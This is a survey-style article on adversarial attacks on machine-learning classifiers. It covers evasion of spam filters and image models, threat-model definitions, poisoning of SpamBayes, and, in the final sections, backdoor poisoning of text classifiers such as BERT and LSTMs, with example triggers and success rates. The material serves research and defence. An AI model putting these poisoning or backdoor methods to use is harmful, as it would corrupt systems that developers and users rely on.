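# Adversarial robustness of machine-learning classifiers: threat models, attacks and defences for images and text

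## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the origins of the field

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Its best-studied targets are classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter is a classifier with two labels, spam and legitimate; an image-recognition model may have a thousand. Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on test inputs from the same source as its training data, but an attacker's inputs don't come from that source. A spammer rewrites a message until it gets through, so a classifier with excellent test results may fail on almost everything the spammer sends. Researchers first studied the problem in email filters, around 2004, and found it in image-recognition neural networks about a decade later.

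### From input to label

A classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. With only two labels, a single score is enough. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, write this score as g(x), where x is the list of numbers that describes the input. Their classifier outputs "legitimate" when g(x) is below zero and "malicious" otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input to an already trained model so that the input crosses this boundary.

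A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score, g(x) = w·x + b. The naive Bayes spam filters of the early 2000s had this form. Each input number was 1 if a certain word occurred in the message and 0 otherwise, and the word's weight was roughly the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A neural network passes the input through several layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear function after each, so its decision boundary can bend. A softmax function usually converts the network's final scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities or as the model's confidence.

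The loss measures how wrong a model's output is, given the correct label. Log-loss, a common choice, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ is the model's parameters, x is the input and y is the correct label. Training changes θ to reduce J on fixed data, while an attacker can leave θ fixed and change x to increase J.

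Both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for every number in the input, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes all the entries in one backward pass. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is w at every input. For a neural network, the gradient varies with the input, so an attacker may have to take a small step, recompute the gradient and take another step.

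### Pixels, tokens and embeddings

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has one brightness value, or three in a colour image, and with 8 bits per value these run from 0 to 255. Software usually rescales them to between 0 and 1, which makes the smallest step 1/255, or about 0.004. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. An attacker can slightly raise or lower any of them, and the result is still an image.

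Text needs more preparation. A program first splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a one-hot vector, as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. A neural network converts this into an embedding, a much shorter vector whose values it learns in training. The text classifier in *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), for example, represents each character by 25 numbers.

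Embeddings are continuous, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them, but a point halfway between two words' embeddings is generally not the embedding of any word. An attacker on text therefore has to swap whole tokens. One swap can be enough to change the predicted label. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto's hundredth birthday, their classifier's output went from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

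### Adversarial examples and how to count them

That altered news item is an adversarial example, an input chosen to make a model err, usually by changing a correctly classified input within set limits. The limits are needed because the correct label must stay the same. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review, for example, will probably change a sentiment classifier's output, but the new output will be correct.

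Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate are easy to confuse. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then modifies those 90 inputs within the allowed limits, and the classifier still labels 30 of them correctly. Its robust accuracy is 30%, because the measure covers all 100 test inputs, including the 10 original errors. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeded, here 60 out of 90, or 67%.

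The last two figures do not add up to 100%, and a low attack success rate can make a poor model look better than it is. A second classifier that labels only 40 inputs correctly, and still labels 30 of those correctly under attack, has the same robust accuracy of 30%, but the attack success rate against it is only 25%. Some papers report the error rate under attack instead, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy.

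High clean accuracy does not protect a classifier against adversarial examples. Ebrahimi and colleagues report an error rate of 8.27% for their news classifier on unmodified texts and an attack success rate of 98.16%. The robust accuracy is therefore below 2%, whether the success rate covers all the texts or only those the model first classified correctly.

### Worst-case change and random noise

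Robustness to an attacker is different from robustness to random noise. Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and each input can change by at most 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can change every input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, for a total increase of 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. If each input instead changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about √10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, a hundred times less.

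Neural networks show a similar gap. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues report that a network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They then trained two more networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack's changes, but these networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked images. A classifier that copes well with blur, static or typing errors may therefore have no defence against someone who deliberately chooses changes that cause mistakes. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research, treat natural changes in the data as a related but separate field.

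### Spam filters, 2004 to 2005

The main finding of the first experiments on spam was already that random and chosen changes had different effects. Statistical filters had worked well at first, but spammers then learned to break up suspicious words with punctuation and to pad their messages with innocent words. It was unclear how much the padding helped.

John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam-filter project, presented two attacks on POPFile at a conference at MIT in 2004, which he recounts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. The second put a web bug in each message, a remote image that loads when someone opens the mail, so the sender learns that it arrived. Graham-Cumming trained a second statistical filter on the words in the messages that had arrived, and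 after 10,000 messages to a single user he had a small set of words that could get a spam through. He judged the attack impractical because blocking remote images defeats it. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought it might still be worthwhile against a large group of people who share one filter configuration.

Wittel and Wu also showed that the attack's success depends greatly on the filter. They made 1,000 versions of a short spam message, each with 100 added words, and ran them through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. With random dictionary words, SpamBayes passed none of the messages as legitimate, though it marked nearly all of them "unsure". It passed 943 when the added words were common English ones. CRM114 caught every message in both tests. Critics objected that the test messages had minimal headers, which real filters use heavily, so the SpamBayes figure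 may be too pessimistic.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled the contest between spammer and filter mathematically, as a game in which the attacker is penalised for every change to a message and rewarded when spam gets through. They worked out which disguise carries the smallest total penalty against a naive Bayes filter whose weights the attacker knows. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before any attack, all 481 when the attacker could add up to 20 words per message, and 408 when the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead.

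Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the disguise. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that an optimal attacker would have turned into that message. Under the word-adding attack, this filter missed 93 spam messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed without an attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. The result rests on the generous assumption that the defender knew the attacker's costs and exact strategy. When the two sides took turns adapting, their strategies never settled. The attacker's favourite words came to indicate spam and fell out of use, then stopped indicating spam and were used again.

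The attacker in that model was also assumed to have perfect knowledge, which Lowd and Meek (2005) called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They asked what an attacker could do by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. Their algorithm starts from a legitimate message and turns it step by step into the desired spam, keeping a step only if the filter still lets the result through. They proved that against a linear filter with yes-or-no features, this never needs more than twice the minimum number of word changes, and the number of test messages grows at most polynomially with the number of features.

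They tried it on two linear spam filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum-entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In the median successful run, it took 23 word changes to get a spam message past the naive Bayes filter and 10 to get one past the maximum-entropy filter. The algorithm never found a usable starting point in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. It needed a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy, which fell to 25,000 and 10,000 when the attacker tried only 1,000 common words.

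In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for methods that took less effort. They found that adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Words that were frequent in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked far better. With the right source of words, adding 150 or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either a naive Bayes or a maximum-entropy filter without any feedback. When the attacker could send test messages, the number fell to 30. Before any attack, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was no safer against an attacker who could send test messages, because it relied on a few words with very large weights, which are the words such an attacker looks for.

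### Malware and images, 2013 to 2014

All these filters were linear, and more complicated classifiers might have held up better. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues investigated this with an attack that works on any classifier whose score has a usable gradient, including neural networks and support vector machines. Support vector machines separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible, and their boundary may be curved. The attack starts from a malicious input and changes it in small steps that lower the score g(x), moving it back whenever it exceeds a maximum distance from the original. An attacker without access to the model trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that.

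Their main test case was malware in PDF files, where the attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove any. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear support vector machine. It also credits their work with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable to such attacks. Biggio and colleagues also illustrated the method on images of handwritten digits.

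Late in the same year Christian Szegedy and colleagues circulated a paper, published in 2014, about much larger image classifiers. Its best-known picture shows a dog that the neural network AlexNet labels an ostrich after a change too small to see (*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, 2021). Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and found theirs by searching for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, reports an average distortion as low as 0.062.

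Random sampling around a correctly classified image was a poor way to find adversarial examples, so ordinary testing would tend to miss them. An image made to fool one network also often fooled another with a different design or different training data, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes, which made the result hard to dismiss as a quirk of one network.

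Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with the fast gradient sign method, a single step computed from the input gradient, which made adversarial examples fast enough to generate in bulk. They also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear, not because they are complex. To support this, they showed that an attack on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks thus shared a weakness with the simple linear models that spammers had been exploiting for a decade.

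Many accounts nevertheless date the field from 2014. Tekeste and colleagues call this "a widespread misconception" and list several surveys and position papers that repeat it. By then the field already had the spam-filter attacks, a framework by Marco Barreno and colleagues that sorted attacks into evasion, poisoning (tampering with the training data) and other categories, and a 2007 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Tekeste and colleagues say that researchers in every area of computing took notice in 2014. The two lines of work have also stayed connected. *HotFlip*, which used gradients to attack neural text classifiers, cites the spam papers of 2004 and 2005 as forerunners, and Daniel Lowd is one of its authors.

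## How a threat model is specified

The spam-filter experiments of 2004 and 2005 gave such different results partly because they assumed different attackers. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer knew the filter's weights, while Lowd and Meek's could only send test messages. Calling a classifier robust therefore means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

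*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can properly test a defence without one. An attacker with no limits can defeat any classifier, and a defender who has not stated the attacker's limits in advance can dismiss any successful attack as unfair. Someone who beats a published defence by going outside its threat model learns something useful about it but does not refute it.

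In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a common vocabulary for these choices, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Its part on "predictive AI", which includes classifiers, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model for evasion attacks usually also limits how far the attacker may change the input.

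### Stage and goal

Attackers can attack a model during training or after deployment. During training, they may poison the model by tampering with the data, labels, parameters or code. After deployment the model is fixed, and attackers either feed it altered inputs (evasion) or use its outputs to learn about the model or its training data (privacy attacks). A backdoor attack usually involves both stages, because the attacker plants a trigger during training and later puts it in an input.

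A defence against attacks at one stage, training or deployment, may do nothing against attacks at the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that adversarial training can protect a classifier against small changes to its inputs and still leave it vulnerable to a backdoor in its training data.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three attacker goals. An availability attack stops other people from getting prompt and reliable service, for instance by poisoning so much training data that accuracy collapses or sending inputs that take unusually long to process. An integrity attack, such as evasion, makes the model produce outputs that suit the attacker. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model.

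An evasion attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. On a classifier with 1,000 labels, an untargeted attacker has 999 ways to succeed, so the task is easier. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports results for the easiest wrong label, the hardest, and one chosen at random. With only two labels the distinction disappears, but the direction of the error still matters. A malware author, for example, wants a detector to pass a malicious program and gains nothing when it blocks a harmless one.

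### Capabilities

The NIST taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. Four are kinds of control: over some of the training data, over the model's parameters, over the inputs to the deployed model ("testing data control"), and over the source code, including any outside libraries the developers use. The fifth, query access, lets the attacker submit inputs and see the predicted labels or confidence scores. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training examples but cannot choose their labels.

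Evasion requires control over the inputs, and attackers who cannot see inside the model usually need query access as well. Researchers tend to assume more of both than attackers have in practice. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Each of the six attacks they asked about, including evasion and poisoning, was possible in some respondents' systems. But researchers often assumed more queries, or control over a larger share of the training data, than these systems would allow. The team recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the sample may not represent industry as a whole.

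### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and parameters, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data similar to the training data.

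These labels are imprecise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticises researchers for using the same terms for different assumptions, and recommends that every threat model give the attacker at least query access and knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm. The term "black-box" alone covers two kinds of attack, which Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *Ares*. In a "soft" black-box attack, the attacker sees the probability of each label, and in a "hard" one, only the final label. Soft attacks are much easier, because the attacker can tell from the probabilities whether a small change helped even when the label stayed the same.

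Few outsiders have white-box access to a commercial system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect network intrusions, assumes a white-box attacker even though it calls such access "highly unrealistic". It argues that a method that withstands this attacker should do even better against a real one.

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and cryptographers have since kept only the key secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a classifier's defender a similar secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it after a leak and that attackers cannot work it out from queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting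 the expected output from the observed one.

White-box tests also cover weaker attackers. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that an attacker who can compute gradients can ignore them and use only the model's outputs. A defence that withstands every white-box attack therefore withstands every black-box attack with the same goal and permitted changes, but the reverse does not hold. Black-box attackers can narrow the gap by training a substitute model on the target's outputs and attacking that. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner consider the white-box assumption realistic as well as cautious.

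A defence that fails a white-box test may still stop most of its real attackers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are worth having because such attackers are more common. White-box results are poor evidence of how often a system will fail in use, though they are the right evidence for a claim of security.

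### The formal definition of robustness

The permitted changes determine the perturbation set S(x), which contains every version of the input x that the attacker may submit. A classifier f is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

A classifier is not robust at x if even one x′ in S(x) gets a different label from x, however rare such inputs are. The definition does not require f(x) to be correct, so a classifier that gives every input the same label is robust everywhere. Robust accuracy also requires correct labels, because it counts a test input only if f(x′) equals the correct label y for every x′ in S(x).

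Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the same idea through the loss. For each input they take the highest loss that any permitted change can cause, and then average over all inputs:

average over (x, y) of [ maximum of J(θ, x′, y) over x′ in S(x) ].

The attacker looks for the maximum inside the brackets, and the defender chooses parameters θ to minimise the average. Other researchers set no fixed limit and instead measure the distance from each input to the nearest misclassified input.

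Researchers usually can't compute these quantities exactly for a large neural network, so they run an attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true figure but never lower.

### ℓp balls and the meaning of 8/255

For images, S(x) is usually a ball, the set of all images within a distance ε of x. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) accordingly writes a threat model as a pair, a way of measuring the change and a maximum size. The measure is usually an ℓp norm. If δ = x′ − x is the change and δ₁ to δ_d are its d numbers, the three common choices are:

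- ℓ∞, the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δ_d|. The attacker may change every number, but none by more than ε.
- ℓ2, the square root of δ₁² + … + δ_d². The attacker may make many tiny changes or a few larger ones.
- ℓ0, how many of the δᵢ are not zero. The attacker may change only a few numbers, but each by any amount. (Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so a colour pixel counts once even if all three of its values change.)

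A common limit for small colour images is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, each value can change by up to 8 in either direction, or about 3% of the range. For a pixel with red 120, green 200 and blue 30, the attacker can set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 192 to 208 and blue from 22 to 38. This gives 17 options for each colour and 4,913 permitted versions of the pixel.

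Images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. The ball around one such image can hold up to 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits, which is far too many to test one by one.

The norms can disagree about which of two changes is larger. For a CIFAR-10 image:

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number by 1/255 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 3,072 |
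| Every number by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| One number from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last change is far outside the 8/255 ℓ∞ ball, but its ℓ2 length is smaller than that of the change above it. The ℓ2 length of a change is at most √d times its ℓ∞ size. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this inequality to convert results from one norm to the other. Since √d grows with the image, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image but about 12 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Reports of robust accuracy therefore need to state the norm, the value of ε and the dataset.

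The ball saves researchers from having to check the label of every altered image. An image that differs from a photograph of a dog by at most 8/255 in each pixel value almost certainly still shows a dog. Attacks can succeed with much smaller changes. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an image classifier with 1,000 labels, give wrong answers by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

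### Probabilistic robustness

Under the worst-case definition, a single misclassified image among the 17^3072 in a ball counts as a failure. Probabilistic robustness is a weaker standard that measures how often random changes cause errors. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it at an input x with correct label y as the probability that f(x + δ) = y, where δ is drawn from a chosen distribution, such as uniform noise of at most γ in each number. They exclude inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, because a classifier that keeps giving a wrong answer under noise is only "robustly wrong".

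The same model can do well by one standard and fail the other. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used neural network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. Its clean accuracy was 94.85%, and its robust accuracy was 0% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. When they added uniform noise of up to 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, the network kept the right label 97.64% of the time. This fell to 76.19% with uniform noise of up to 0.08, and to 61.88% with Gaussian noise at the 0.08 setting.

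Zhang and colleagues consider the probabilistic standard more practical because a small risk of error is acceptable in many applications. That is reasonable for sensor noise, but this network, despite its 97.64%, had no protection against an attacker. Random testing can also miss rare accidents. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that happens one time in a billion.

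### A spammer and a researcher

The elements of a threat model can differ greatly between attackers, such as a spammer who wants to get an advertisement past a mail filter and a researcher who measures the robust accuracy of an image classifier on CIFAR-10.

| Element | Spammer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity: the filter labels spam as legitimate | Integrity: the classifier gives any wrong label |
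| Capability | Writes the whole message; can send test messages to an account of their own | Sets each pixel value directly; queries without limit |
| Knowledge | Black-box, or gray-box if the type of filter is known | White-box |
| Starting point | Any message that carries the advertisement | An image from the test set |
| Permitted changes | Anything, as long as readers still understand the offer | At most 8/255 in each number |
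| Order of moves | Both sides keep adapting | The model is fixed and the attacker moves last |

The researcher's result is easy to state and repeat. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 93.07% and a robust accuracy of 2.25% against a ten-step gradient attack within the 8/255 limit. No single figure like this describes the spammer's success, which depends on how many test messages the mail provider tolerates, how soon the provider retrains the filter and how garbled a message can be before readers stop buying.

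The same spammer may fit several threat models. If the filter learns from users' reports, the spammer can open accounts and mark spam as legitimate. The attack then takes place at the training stage, and the spammer's capability is control over training data. A defence against reworded messages may not help against this attack.

### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

The greatest difference between the two is in the permitted changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences used rules like the researcher's, in which the attacker receives a random test input and may alter it within an ℓp ball. Many of these papers cited security as their motive. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real systems where attackers face such rules, and sorted attackers into five classes by what constrains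 them:

- Indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker receives an input and may change it only so slightly that a person cannot tell it from the original.
- Content-preserving perturbation. The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture to fool a copyright detector, and the viewers will gladly put up with it.
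- Non-suspicious input. The attacker may use any input that seems genuine to a person. Someone whose face is on a list of banned visitors can wear any disguise that the guards take for a real face.
- Content-constrained input. The attacker may use any input that carries a certain payload. Spam and malware belong here.
- Unconstrained input. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

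They found convincing cases for every class except the first, which is the closest to the ℓp rules. An attacker may prefer a subtle change, but if that fails, an obvious change or a different starting point will often work. Even for subtle changes, ℓp distance is a poor measure of how visible the change is. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change in any ℓp norm.

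Attackers in many of the usual examples also have simpler options. An attacker who wants to confuse self-driving cars could knock a stop sign over instead of adding the carefully computed pattern that researchers often imagine. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences lower accuracy on unmodified inputs, which makes this attack easier.

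Two tests of how far ℓp robustness carries over used Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which was then the best defence on MNIST against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. One attack could change only background pixels, but by any amount. It left the digits readable and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. The other attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six queries to cause an error.

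Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and concluded in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than computed ones and just as hard to stop. Apruzzese and colleagues studied phishing pages that had left a commercial detector uncertain, and found that most were unlike anything in its training data. They identified 100 adversarial examples, and Vassilev and colleagues report that the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images in these without using optimisation. This sample cannot rule out computed attacks elsewhere, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged when presenting the study.

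Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the weight the paper gives to ordinary test errors. He argued that security depends more on whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it and reuse it against other models. To choose between clean and robust accuracy, he would estimate how often attackers will be present. In one comparison, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

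### The case for studying ℓp balls anyway

Carlini and colleagues accept that the ℓp threat model is "highly limited", but argue that a classifier that fails within a small ℓp ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, likewise call robustness within the ball necessary but not sufficient.

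This argument depends on the attacker's perturbation set containing the ball. The boxing pirate can crop the picture, but can also change each pixel by 8/255, so a detector that fails within the ball also fails against the pirate. An attacker who has to act through a camera, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, can't control individual pixels. Evtimov and colleagues say that most of the attackers who matter in practice cannot make small-magnitude changes to a model's input. Robustness within the ball is therefore necessary against attackers who control the image file, but it is much less certain that it is necessary against those who control only the scene in front of the camera.

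The other argument for the ball is that it makes research measurable. Two laboratories that use the same images, norm and ε can compare their defences directly, which they cannot do with a limit such as "any message that readers still understand". According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the ℓp problem in 2014 meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. This had not happened by 2018. The best methods trained classifiers directly for a particular ball and did not seem to help outside it. Rando and colleagues describe the toy problem itself as still largely unsolved.

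Gilmer and colleagues ask that a paper claiming to improve security base its threat model on at least one real system. They do not ask researchers to stop studying small perturbations, but they ask that papers doing so for other reasons state those reasons.

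## Attacks on training data and on confidential information

Poisoning is possible wherever a classifier learns from data that outsiders can supply, such as users' spam reports, product reviews or web pages. Privacy attacks, which target confidential information, usually need only access to the trained model.

Poisoning attacks differ in which outputs they change. Availability poisoning makes a classifier worse on all kinds of input, until it is no longer worth using. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few inputs the attacker chose in advance. Backdoor poisoning changes the output for any input that contains the attacker's trigger.

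### The poisoned spam filter of 2008

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, one of the filters that Wittel and Wu had tested. They assumed that the filter's owner regularly retrains it on incoming mail. The attacker can send emails with any body text, but the owner correctly labels them all as spam.

In their "dictionary attack", each email contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. SpamBayes scores a word by dividing the share of spam that contains it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "meeting" occurs in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.02), or 0.09, which strongly suggests legitimate mail. After 101 attack emails containing the word are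 added to the training set as spam, its score is 0.52. The scores of the other words in the attack also rise, so legitimate mail starts to look like spam.

Attack emails containing 90,000 common words from online discussion groups caused the SpamBayes filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when they made up 1% of the training messages. At that error rate, most users would switch the filter off, and the spammer's advertisements would get through. The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests because the emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set.

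Nelson and colleagues also tried a "focused attack", which blocks one expected message. A company might use it to hide a competitor's bid from a customer by sending the customer spam full of the competitor's name and products. With 300 attack emails and a training set of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target message changed the filter's output for 60% of the 20 targets.

Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, trains small filters with and without each new email and discards the email if it causes too many errors on other messages. In a preliminary test, it caught every dictionary-attack email and discarded no ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack because those emails cause errors on a message that has not arrived yet.

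Real attackers have also tried poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter, and that Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within a day because users had taught it to misbehave. They consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. In the cases they list, the systems kept learning from new inputs after release.

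### Targeted poisoning and clean labels

Targeted poisoning is easy for an attacker who controls the labels. To get a particular message past a classifier, the attacker can add several near-copies of it to the training data, all labelled "legitimate". Often, however, somebody else assigns the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware collection, but antivirus programs may label it. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. The 2008 attacks on SpamBayes meet this definition, since every attack email was spam and was labelled "spam".

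Most research on targeted poisoning assumes clean labels. One method slightly changes a correctly labelled training image until the network represents it internally in almost the same way as the target image. After training on the altered image, the network tends to give the target the same label. According to Vassilev and colleagues, nearly all these attacks have been tested only on images.

Overall accuracy hardly changes when a classifier mislabels a few inputs, so developers cannot rely on it to detect targeted poisoning. They can restrict who may add training data and record where each example came from, but this does not help if a trusted source is poisoned. They can also train with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example. This usually lowers accuracy, and its guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned examples grows.

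### A backdoor in a sentiment classifier

A sentiment classifier labels reviews as positive or negative. To plant a backdoor in one, an attacker picks a trigger that reviews almost never contain, such as the letters "cf", and inserts it into a small number of negative reviews. The attacker then changes the labels of those reviews to "positive" and adds them to the training data. After the developer trains the classifier on this data, the attacker can add "cf" to a negative review and the classifier will probably label it positive.

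The mechanism is easiest to see in a naive Bayes classifier, whose word weights are logarithms of frequency ratios. Suppose there are 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews, and the attacker adds 100 reviews that contain "cf" and are labelled positive. No review labelled negative contains the word, so the classifier adds one imaginary occurrence to each class to avoid dividing by zero. The ratio is then about 100 and the weight about 4.6, twice the weight of a word ten times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The classifier multiplies this weight by zero when a review does not contain "cf", so accuracy on clean reviews hardly changes.

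Neural networks also learn to associate a trigger with a label. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) used the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" as the trigger, which readers are less likely to notice than a meaningless word. They inserted it at random places in negative film reviews and changed the labels. When the poisoned reviews equalled 1% of a training set of 10,000, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time, and accuracy on unmodified reviews stayed within 2% of a clean model's. The attacker needed no knowledge of the network. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) reports that attacks using rare trigger words succeeded 100% of the time against a news classifier with 93.9% accuracy on clean text.

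Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test texts come from the same source as clean training texts and do not contain the trigger. A tester who suspected a single-word trigger could try all 30,000 words in a typical vocabulary, but there are 900 million possible pairs of words, and the trigger may not be a word at all. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) used as triggers a change of grammatical tense and zero-width characters, which the classifier processes even though they are invisible on the screen.

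Backdoors are harder to plant with clean labels, meaning that every poisoned example keeps its correct label. The attacker can add the trigger only to reviews that are already positive, and the classifier learns the trigger less readily because the other words already predict the label. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, tested clean-label attacks on BERT, a neural network pre-trained on large amounts of text, and poisoned 2% of the training set with rare words. On short film reviews, the attack succeeded 93.1% of the time, and accuracy on clean reviews was 90.3%, compared with 90.7% without poisoning. On long reviews, the attack succeeded only 6.5% of the time.

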